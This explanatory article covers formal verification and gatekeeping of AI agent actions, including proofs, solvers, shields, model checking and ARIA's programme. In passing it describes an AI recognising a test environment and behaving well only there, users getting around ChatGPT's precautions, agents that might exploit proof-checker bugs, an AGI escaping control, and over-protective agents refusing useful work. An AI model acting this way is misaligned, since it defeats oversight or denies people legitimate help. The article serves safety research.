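# Formal verification of AI agent actions against stated fundamental rules

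## What does it mean to prove that an action obeys a rule?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have used it for decades on chip designs and critical software. Some researchers now propose using it for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions affecting the world outside them, such as paying money, sending a message or moving a robot. Under these proposals, an agent would act only after a computer had checked a proof that the action obeys a short list of fundamental rules, such as "do no harm" or "do not lie".

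Suppose a household lets an AI agent pay its bills, under the rule that the bank account must never fall below €500. The agent proposes paying a plumber €300. A verifier checks this action against a world model, which records that the account holds €900 and that a card charge of up to €150 may still arrive. A gatekeeper, the only component that can reach the bank, releases the payment only if the verifier finds that no outcome in the model breaks the rule.

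An action here is one step, described precisely enough for a program to examine it before it happens. The rule is a requirement on behaviour, and the formal rule is that requirement written in logic or mathematics, which in this example is "balance ≥ 500 at all times". The world model is a mathematical description of the states the world can be in and what each action can lead to. It can be tiny, as in this example, or very large.

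If the card charge is c, paying the plumber €300 leaves a balance of 600 − c. Since c can be as large as 150, the account could end at €450, so the verifier rejects the action. If the agent instead proposes to pay €250 now and the rest later, the balance is 650 − c, which is at least 500 for every charge the model allows, so the gatekeeper lets the payment through. That line of algebra is a proof, and it covers every possible charge without anyone having to check them one by one.

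### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof includes every step, even those that a proof on paper leaves for a competent reader to fill in. The mathematician Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that people generally leave the checking to computers.

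Finding such a proof is harder than checking it. Anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but a person who sees only 8,051 has to search for its factors. The gap is usually much wider with proofs, because the searcher must choose at every point among many possible next steps, most of which don't lead to a proof, while the checker only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones.

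The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is an extreme case of a proof being hard to find but easy to check. It stayed open for more than a century and a half, until Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof on 20 November 2026, in 17 million lines of the formal language Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checking program accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and that another took just under 28 minutes on 80. Checking still required substantial computing resources. The file unpacks to about 62 gigabytes, and a slower, single-threaded check was still running when Sutherland posted those results.

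Finding proofs has also become easier, at least where people already know the argument and only need to formalize it. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour, whereas Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026. This change probably matters more than any single theorem for a scheme in which an agent may have to supply a proof with every action.

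Checking a proof is separate from finding it, so nobody has to trust whoever found it. According to the guide *What is the kernel?*, bugs in the search do no harm if a small checking program, the kernel, checks the result. *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (Harrison) gives the size of that system's kernel as about 400 lines of code. A proof that a small program can check independently of its producer is one kind of certificate. An untrusted agent could therefore write the certificate for its own action, and a false certificate should fail the check.

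Kernels have bugs too. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a flaw that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. The usual safeguard is a second checker written by a different programmer. In this case the second checker, nanoda, had an unrelated bug, and according to the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the code that exploited the kernel's flaw also got past a week-old version of nanoda. Developers have responded with more checkers, 36 at the latest count, and with checkers that are themselves proved correct. Breitner (2026), who wrote one of these verified checkers, reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being instructed to. This is somewhat reassuring, but a gatekeeper for agents still has to allow for one that tries.

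### Solvers, model checkers and proof assistants

For a rule as simple as the household's, nobody has to write a proof by hand. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether any values make a formula about numbers, strings and similar data true. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a school puzzle in which Alice in 10 years will be twice as old as Bob is now, and Bob in 22 years will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, and gives their ages as 18 and 14. To prove a claim, the user enters the assumptions together with the opposite of the claim. If the solver returns "unsat", the claim follows from the assumptions. For the €300 payment, the solver receives 0 ≤ c ≤ 150 and 600 − c < 500, and finds a case that breaks the rule, such as c = 120. For the €250 payment, the limits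 on c stay the same but the second formula becomes 650 − c < 500, and the solver returns "unsat". Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle every logical question, so solvers work mostly with kinds of formula that a program can decide, and use rules of thumb for the rest. Sometimes a solver gives no answer, and a cautious gatekeeper then has to refuse the action.

The household's rule applies "at all times", but the arithmetic above covers only the next payment. The natural tool for longer periods is a model checker. *Model Checking*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, whose work founded the field in 1981, describes it as an algorithm that decides whether an abstract model of a system satisfies a formula of temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". For the household, the checker would start from today's balance and follow every sequence of bills,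 charges and wages that the model permits. If a sequence takes the account below €500, the checker prints it as a counterexample, so people know where to look. The number of states is a problem, since thirty independent yes-or-no facts already give more than a billion combinations. Practical model checkers therefore depend on ways of treating large groups of states together.

A proof assistant can handle a much wider range of statements but automates less of the work of proving them. In Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs, and a kernel checks every step. Users can state almost any mathematical claim, including claims about a whole program on all its possible inputs, but somebody then has to come up with the proof. They can draw on Mathlib, a shared library that holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's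 figures. Software companies also use Lean. One project listed on Lean's website is Cedar, a language in which customers of Amazon's cloud business write rules about who may access what. Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a Lean model of Cedar and then compare the model with the code that actually runs.

### Testing, proofs about the network and proofs about the action

Developers mostly judge AI systems by trying many inputs, including hostile ones, and checking the outputs. In the household's case, a tester might try the €300 payment with card charges of €0, €50 and €100. All three leave at least €500 in the account, so the tester would pass the payment, even though any charge above €100 would take the balance below €500.

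Real access rules contain the same kind of mistake. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) includes a rule that opens two network ports, 80 and 443, but only on production machines. An agent tidies up the rule and leaves out the production check for the second port. Tests run only on production machines will show no difference between the old and new rules, but a verifier that compares them for all inputs will find it.

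*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework that combines a world model, a formal rule and a verifier, and makes the general case against relying on tests. It argues that testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. Test results also apply only to conditions like those of the test. A self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human stepping in would probably have a low estimated failure rate, but other drivers may start to behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. An AI system might even recognise the test environment and behave well only there.

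Testing is still useful because it finds concrete failures that developers can fix, and it examines the real system directly, without relying on a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that careful experiments could support much stronger claims than experiments do now. They object to relying on experiments alone for confidence in a system that could do great damage.

One could also try to prove facts about the neural network inside the agent, for instance that its output stays within certain bounds for every input in a certain range. Such statements make sense because a network is a mathematical function, and tools for proving them are appearing. Lean's timeline for 2026 includes TorchLean, which connects Lean with PyTorch, a common library for building networks. Such proofs still look distant for large language models, which have billions of numerical settings determined by training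 rather than chosen one by one by engineers. Whether a message harms somebody also depends on who reads it and what they do next, so it cannot be determined from the network's output alone.

Proofs about each proposed action do not require analyzing the network. In the household example, the verifier needs the amount, the balance and the range of possible charges, but not the agent's reasons. The proof about the €250 payment would be the same whether the agent were a language model, a person or a random number generator. The family could also replace the agent without redoing any of the work on the rule or the world model.

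The proof shows that the balance stays above the limit, but not that the plumber did the job or even exists. It also offers no protection if the agent can pay without going through the gatekeeper, so the gatekeeper must hold the credentials needed to pay. NVIDIA's OpenShell, a system for running agents in isolation, works roughly this way. A supervisor outside the agent's workspace checks the agent's outgoing requests, can allow a read while blocking a write to the same service, and keeps the real passwords where the agent can't access them.

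### What the proof depends on

Every such proof holds relative to a world model and a formal rule, so its guarantee is only as reliable as they are. Suppose the family forgot to enter a yearly insurance payment of €200 that leaves the account next week. The proof for the €250 payment is still valid and any checker will accept it, but the account will drop to €450 even if no card charge arrives. Engineers use the term "trusted base" for everything a guarantee depends on that the proof itself does not check. Here it includes the world model, the formal rule, the verifier (or, where there is a certificate, the small program that checks it) and the gatekeeper's control over the bank account.

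Mathematicians who use Lean have the same difficulty with statements, although they don't need a world model. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because a false statement has no proof. A true statement that is weaker than its author meant may be proved without revealing the mistake. OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and by Xena's count, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the proofs had passed could easily have assumed so.

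For this reason the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the statement separately from the proof. Mathlib already had a definition that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A rule such as "do no harm" has no such agreed definition. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a formal version would have to define both harm and causation, and that neither is easy to define in general, although theoretical proposals exist.

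## Who has proposed that machines check their actions this way?

Researchers have proposed such checks since at least 1994, and most have had to work around the lack of an agreed definition of harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, started from the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not injure people or, through inaction, let them come to harm. Their scheme uses a list of conditions that the agent must not break, written by people, instead of a general definition of harm. The agent's planner, the program that combines actions into a plan, tests each action against the list.

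### A planner that refuses

One of their examples is a software agent told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. To prevent this, its owner could give it the constraint

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

which requires that every f stays either on a backup tape or on the disk as a file. More exactly, let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ the state after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that is true in W₀ is also true in every Wⱼ.

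The agent therefore only has to avoid causing new violations. If a private file is already readable by everyone when the agent starts, the agent needn't protect it. An agent that does nothing satisfies every such constraint, so the constraints can never contradict one another. The drawback is that dont-disturb covers only the first half of Asimov's rule. Weld and Etzioni considered agents that also stop people from harming themselves, but guessed that users would find such agents extremely annoying. These agents might also turn down useful work to spend all their time looking for dangers.

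Suppose the planner is considering a command that deletes the file paper.tex. It first works out when the command would break the constraint, which is when the tape holds no copy. It then has four options:

- It can keep the action if the troubling effect was already true at the start.
- If the effect occurs only under some condition, it can add a step that makes the condition false.
- It can add a step that makes the effect harmless, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
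- It can refuse the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

The first two don't help here, because the file exists and deletion always removes it. The planner must back the file up or refuse, even if that means disobeying the user.

A second kind of constraint, called restore, is weaker. The agent may break it along the way but must undo the violation by the end, for instance by recompressing any files it had to uncompress. A direct order overrides a restore constraint but not a dont-disturb constraint.

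Weld and Etzioni also considered having the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action is harmless. They called this elegant but computationally intractable. Their own test needs little computation, and the amount grows only with the number of effects an action has and the length of the constraint. However, it assumes that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a fully predictable result. These assumptions fail for the household with the plumber's bill, because a card charge of unknown size may arrive from outside. Weld and Etzioni said the most important question they left open was how to weaken such assumptions.

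### Robots with a code of ethics

Twelve years later, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed the approach that Weld and Etzioni had rejected as requiring too much computation. Robots would take only actions that a prover could show to be permissible in a deontic logic, which has symbols for what an agent ought to do. People would choose the ethical code, and Bringsjord and his colleagues expressed no preference among ethical theories. Specialists would then translate the code into formulas and add general truths, such as those about the order of events in time, and local facts, such as a hospital's floor plan. If the prover could not settle a case, the robot would stop and wait for human overseers to resolve it.

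Their main reason was that they thought proofs could establish trust better than tests. They also pointed out that ethicists already argue in explicit statements, which logic handles better than numerical methods do, and that a system could explain its proofs to overseers in ordinary English.

They illustrated the method with two robots in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support, whose organs could save five other people, and the other looks after a patient who needs a very expensive painkiller. In the best outcome, the first patient stays on life support and the second gets the drug. The prover checks whether this outcome follows from each of four candidate codes. It follows from only one, which forbids the robots to end life support or delay the drug. The result is modest because the code mentions both actions by name, so the prover doesn't have to work out whether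 an action is harmful, and because the proof assumes that the robots obey the code.

Bringsjord and colleagues were frank about the difficulties, the most interesting of which concerns people who fail in their duties. They took an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm and put it in a hospital:

1. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones operates, he tells the patient that he is going to.
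3. If Jones doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he is going to.
4. Jones doesn't operate.

None of these statements is far-fetched, but in standard deontic logic, the first two imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, and the last two imply that he ought not to. The logic doesn't allow both. Anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, so one surgeon's lapse could let a robot that acts on proofs prove that every action is permissible. Some deontic logics avoid the problem, and the authors were working on adapting them.

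They expected speed to be less of an obstacle. They estimated that a code and its background facts would take at most about four million formulas, which they thought provers could already handle fast enough. They also recommended keeping robots out of life-or-death situations whose governing principles nobody can state in plain language.

### Simulating each action first

Predicting what an action will do is a separate problem from judging it. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and anyone nearby before the robot moves. A scoring step then rates the danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). In their example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole in the ground.

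| Robot's next action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, accepting a low-speed collision to keep the person out of the hole. Unlike dont-disturb, this rule also covers harm through inaction.

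The team tested the idea with small wheeled robots and a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, which could not sense the hole, stood in for the person. Every half second the engine, running on a nearby laptop, simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions. It assumed the second robot would continue in a straight line. This wasn't quite true, but the frequent updates corrected for the error. The first robot stayed out of the hole in every run, and when there was one robot to rescue, it succeeded every time.

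The team then added a second "person", at the same distance from the hole as the first. Winfield (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, reports that in 33 runs the robot rescued one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, although it had time to save at least one. The videos showed that it sometimes "dithers", setting off towards one and then turning towards the other until it is too late to save either. The engine starts afresh every half second and keeps no record of which rescue is under way, so each move can look right when the engine picks it even though the sequence fails. Any scheme that checks actions one at a time has to deal with this problem. The team decided against adding a tie-breaking rule because they thought it should be chosen on ethical grounds and not by engineers.

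A later paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), applied the same approach to humanoid robots, with a second humanoid standing in for the person. In four experiments, the first robot kept the second from harm.

### What model checking proved about such robots

Experiments like these cover only the runs that somebody performs. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the consequence engine as a program that a model checker could explore completely. To keep the number of states finite, they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

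The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever falls into the hole, because in this model people sometimes do. The robot moves in straight lines, and the hole is sometimes between it and the person in danger. The checker instead proved, for each person, the weaker property that they do not fall in if they are in danger and the robot has a safe path to them.

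This property does not guarantee that a person stays safe. Using a second tool, which calculates probabilities, Dennis and colleagues found that in the same model the first person never falls into the hole, but the second does with probability 0.71875. The property still holds for the second person because, whenever both people were in danger at once, the hole happened to block the robot's way to that person. They traced this to the robot's first move, which always took it to the far corner of the grid. They had not necessarily expected the property to hold for both people, since a robot with a clear path to each would have to leave one at risk.

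They also tested the engine without any grid. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as a person falling into the hole or the robot colliding with something. The checker went through all 65,536 cases and proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a person in the hole only if every other action is predicted to do so too. This is probably the most useful of their results, because it doesn't depend on the layout of one small grid. It shows that the engine follows the intended priorities whatever the simulator predicts, but not that the predictions are right. The engine looks only one action ahead, so it can't detect that a harmless step leads to a position where every next step is bad.

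In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues had earlier applied model checking to a software agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent normally follows ordinary plans, which the researchers assume are already ethical. If none of these works, it gets new ones from a planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent compares plans by the most serious concern each might violate.

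In one scenario the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damage to the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks hitting a member of staff, and going straight on risks hitting a manned aircraft. The agent turns left. However, the code printed in the paper numbers the four concerns in the opposite order from the paper's own definition, so as printed it would send the aircraft straight on. This is probably a slip, but it is an easy mistake to make in a formal rule, and a proof that the agent follows its ranking would not reveal it.

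In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) verified that an agent of this kind chooses the plan it believes is the most ethical available. The agent may still cause harm if every alternative looks worse. A gatekeeper that only refuses bad actions is stricter, but refusing doesn't help if, for example, an aircraft is already rolling without brakes.

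These proofs take the ranking of concerns as given. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes an "ethical Turing test" for the ranking itself, which compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. The test works only where ethicists agree, and Dennis and Fisher (2024) point out in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that some dilemmas have no agreed solution. They also doubt that collecting the values of the people affected is enough to guarantee a correct system.

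### Proofs as a defence against superhuman AI

The robot researchers were mostly concerned with machines that might make a bad choice, while Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) that might be malicious, or controlled by malicious people, and better than any human at finding weaknesses. They argue that training such a system so that it rarely behaves badly isn't enough. Proof offers stronger protection because no system, however intelligent, can prove something false.

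Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs only proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it meets a stated requirement. Devices such as drones and laboratory machines would also enforce "provable contracts", formal conditions that the device checks before it acts. Their example is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a deadly virus. The design software would have to prove its design safe for humans, the DNA synthesis machine would not start without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off.

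They expected that the powerful systems people deploy would generally not be neural networks, which they considered too messy to verify. Neural networks would do the learning, and AI tools would turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code with a proof. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker. Humans would remain in charge of the requirements, and AI would help them make sure nothing was missing.

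Tegmark and Omohundro say that to be certain an AGI "never lies", doesn't escape and doesn't develop biological weapons, its owners would have to set these as requirements and run only versions proved to meet them. This is reasonable as a conditional statement, but it depends on someone being able to write "never lies" as a formal requirement, which the paper doesn't do. The requirements they describe as easy to write are of a different kind, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. They leave harder ones, such as "don't drive humanity extinct", for later.

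Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. They infer from the finite number of states in a computer that a safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a capable AGI may find. The argument works for a machine that the axioms describe completely. For a requirement about viruses or people, a missing proof may only mean that the axioms leave something out, and the failure they allow might be impossible in reality.

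Their 2023 forecast that automated theorem proving was on the verge of a revolution has held up well. AI systems have since found and formalized proofs of famous theorems. Developing the hardware is a larger task. Their list of open problems includes sensors that an attacker can't fool and proofs that a device will detect every physically possible form of tampering.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

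The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency, has funded a related programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann summarizes the original thesis from early 2024, which had a technical aim and a political one. The programme would show that frontier AI can do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. That success would then help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeepers. The work had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications.

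ARIA dropped the machine-learning part in November 2025. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the programme had meant to fund seemed likely to arrive anyway. He thought ARIA would probably select none of the teams applying for the next phase. When he mentioned this, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the work right away, and they did. The £18 million set aside for it went to the tools instead.

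ARIA then changed the applications. It had planned to demonstrate AI with quantitative safety guarantees in physical systems, as a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. The plan relied partly on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA now says the pace of progress has shown this to be wrong. It cancelled the next round of physical applications, let the existing projects finish, and moved its main focus to cybersecurity.

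By May 2026 the political aim had changed as well. Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. Cybersecurity comes first because AI is getting better at attacking software and verified software has a good record against attacks. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But verification became much more laborious as systems grew, and ARIA hopes that AI can now do most of that work. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections increasingly run over the open internet. In June 2026 ARIA was inviting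 some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them, with applications due by 1 July.

ARIA's stated reasons for the change are the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers don't work. The programme's first demonstrations will now mostly concern software that AI agents write, rather than the actions those agents take. The new thesis still allows for checks on actions. One possible application it describes combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of all three together.

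One of the open questions in the thesis applies to every proposal that relies on an untrusted AI to write proofs. The tools should let people use AI agents without blindly trusting them, but Ammann accepts that how much the agents can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

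## What must be proved before an action is allowed?

The verifier must prove that, in every outcome the world model allows, the action follows the rule and leaves the agent with an acceptable next move. The guarantee holds in the real world only if several other conditions are also met, and only some of these can be proved.

### A refund agent with a daily cap

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent refund customers, under the rule that refunds may not total more than £500 a day. By early afternoon, the shop's records show £380 paid. Up to £40 more is pending, meaning the agent has sent refunds to the payment company but hasn't heard whether they went through. A customer asks for £90 back, and the agent proposes to pay it.

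The gatekeeper turns this proposal into a query for an SMT solver. As with the household's payments, the query asks for a violation. In the input language that most of these solvers share, it looks like this:

```
(declare-const pending Real)
(assert (and (<= 0 pending) (<= pending 40)))
(assert (> (+ 380 pending 90) 500))
(check-sat)
```

The first line introduces an unknown amount, and the second limits it to the range in the records. The third adds the condition that the day's total exceeds the cap. The last has the solver check whether any value meets both conditions. The solver returns "sat", because any pending amount above £30 meets both. If £35 is pending, for example, the total comes to £505. The gatekeeper therefore refuses the refund.

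The agent then proposes £80 and leaves the other £10 for the next day. The total would now be £460 plus any pending refunds, so breaking the cap would take more than £40 in pending refunds, which the second line excludes. The solver returns "unsat" and the payment goes through. The day's total can be at most £500, which the rule permits.

Tools for restricting AI agents already use queries of this form. *Policy Prover*, a guide to one of them, describes how the tool encodes an agent's network and file permissions as constraints and checks whether any concrete values satisfy a dangerous property.

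### The definition in symbols

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI formally in an appendix. Let A be the set of actions, S the set of states of the world and O the set of observations. Δ(X) stands for all probability distributions over a set X, and 𝒫(X) for all subsets of X. The definition has four parts:

- The policy is a function π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A). It takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
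- The world model is a function m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)). It takes a state and an action and gives a set of probability distributions over what the agent observes next and which state comes next.
- The safety specification is a function ψ: Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. It gives each policy a score between 0 and 1 relative to a model.
- The verifier is an algorithm V: Π × M → 𝒫([0, 1]). It computes or estimates that score, and its answer may be a range.

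The combination ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ is a guaranteed safe AI system if V(π, m) is in a set of permissible values.

The world model returns a set of distributions because people often don't know the probabilities. If the shop knew how often pending refunds fail, a single distribution would be enough. But it knows only that the amount lies between £0 and £40, so its model contains every distribution over that range, and the verifier has to allow for all of them.

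The score could be the lowest probability, over everything the model allows, that the day's refunds stay within £500. A full proof would let the verifier return {1}. If it could prove only that the probability is at least 0.999, it would return the range from 0.999 to 1, and the shop would have to decide beforehand whether that is good enough.

This definition assigns a score to a whole policy, while a gatekeeper checks one action at a time. But the agent and the gatekeeper together also form a policy. If the gatekeeper lets through only approved actions, it may be possible to prove that this combined policy obeys the rule whatever the agent proposes.

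### From one action to a whole run

The check on the £80 refund covers one payment, but the shop wants the cap to hold all day. Mathematical induction can cover every payment. It proves a statement for the first case, then proves that if the statement holds for one case, it holds for the next.

Let I be a set of states in which the rule holds, called the safe set. The argument needs three facts:

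1. The run starts in a state in I.
2. From any state in I, every action that the gatekeeper permits leads only to states in I, whichever outcome occurs.
3. In every state in I, the gatekeeper permits at least one action.

The first state is in I by the first fact. If the state after k actions is in I, then the state after k + 1 actions is also in I, by the second fact. Every state in the run is therefore in I, however many actions the agent takes, so the rule holds throughout. The third fact ensures that the agent never reaches a state where the gatekeeper has to refuse every action.

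For the refund agent, let r be the recorded total and q the most that the pending refunds could add up to. The safe set contains every state in which r + q ≤ 500. The gatekeeper permits a refund of x only if r + q + x ≤ 500, and x is then added to q. When the payment company confirms a refund, the amount moves from q to r and the sum stays the same. When a refund fails, the sum falls. The agent can also always leave a request until tomorrow, which changes neither number. All three facts hold as long as the day starts correctly. At midnight r goes back to zero, but q shouldn't if refunds from the previous evening may still go through and count towards the new day.

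This safe set is simple because a shop within its cap can always stay within it by waiting. In other settings, a state can obey the rule even though a later violation is unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, because beyond a certain point braking can't stop it in time. States beyond that point must stay out of the safe set, even if the car has not yet fallen. A gatekeeper that checked only whether the next state obeys the rule would let the car enter them. The robots' consequence engine, which looked one action ahead, had the same weakness.

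### Computing the safe set in advance

Alshiekh and colleagues use a program to compute the safe set before the agent starts. They call the resulting gatekeeper a shield. They designed it for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so it is likely to try some bad ones.

The main example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent learns to open and close the inlet valve in a way that saves energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

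The program treats this as a game between the controller and the environment. The controller sets the valve, and the environment picks any flows within the limits. The controller loses if the level or the valve ever breaks a rule. The program starts with all positions that satisfy the rules and removes those from which the environment can force a loss on the next move. It repeats this with the remaining positions until it can remove no more. The result is the largest possible safe set, which game theorists call the winning region. Most of the 602 positions in the tank's game are winning.

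Anyone can check the outcome by hand. The shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve has to stay open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres, so from 93 the level could reach 99, the highest the model treats as safe. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, during which users may draw off 3 litres.

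A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the agent may submit several actions in order of preference. The shield takes the first safe one, or picks an action itself if none is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always has a safe action to offer and that the rules hold as long as the real tank behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in the model.

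The shield's own choice of action serves as a fallback. For the refund agent, the fallback is to wait, but waiting doesn't work for the tank, which runs dry if the valve stays shut. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about self-driving cars. Disabling the controller of a moving car is dangerous, so the car needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. In their example, the backup has fewer rules and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. This makes sense because the backup may have to take over when the main model has turned out to be wrong.

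Shields are not widely used. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this mainly to a lack of software connecting shield construction with standard learning tools, and offers a library, TempestPy, to fill the gap. Someone must still supply the model, and other research addresses cases where it is large or incomplete. In *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) consider agents that see only part of the state. They split the model into linked parts and compute the shields in parallel, which makes construction more efficient. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield that grows as data comes in. It uses separate data to propose a larger safe set and to test it, and adopts the larger set only if the test succeeds.

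The induction argument works for rules that forbid something absolutely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the argument doesn't work for rules that allow a small probability of harm. One common kind of shield blocks any action that raises the risk by more than a set factor. Every action may pass that test while the risk over the whole run exceeds what the rule allows.

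They also prove that no shield for such a rule can be both safe and free of unnecessary refusals. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. In each room it can take a harmless action or one that is certain to end in disaster, and the rule allows up to a 50% chance of disaster. An agent that would take the disastrous action in only one of the rooms follows the rule, but an agent that would take it in both breaks it. The shield can check what the agent does in the room it enters, but not what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the disastrous action in both rooms, it isn't safe. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent that would take it only in that room and so was following the rule.

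### Who supplies the proof

A shield needs no proof from the agent, because the program that built it has already checked the possible states. Checking them isn't practical when an action involves, say, installing new software, so the gatekeeper can require the agent to supply the proof.

This idea comes from research on operating systems. Some programs run faster if part of their code, such as a filter that picks out the network packets they need, runs inside the core of the operating system. Faulty or malicious code there could overwrite almost anything. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that the operating system publish a safety policy, a set of requirements for such code. Whoever supplies the code attaches a formal proof that it meets these requirements. The operating system checks the proof before running the code, and then doesn't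 need to monitor the code as it runs.

They called this proof-carrying code. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* presented it as a general way to run programs from untrusted sources. It needs no cryptography or outside authority, because the host checks a proof about the program itself rather than a digital signature showing who supplied it. If someone alters the code in transit, the host rejects it unless the proof still fits, in which case the altered code is also safe.

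An agent could attach a certificate to an action in the same way. This would be pointless for the refund, since a solver settles the question almost instantly. It makes more sense when a proof takes hours to find and seconds to check, because the agent proposing the action must then find the proof.

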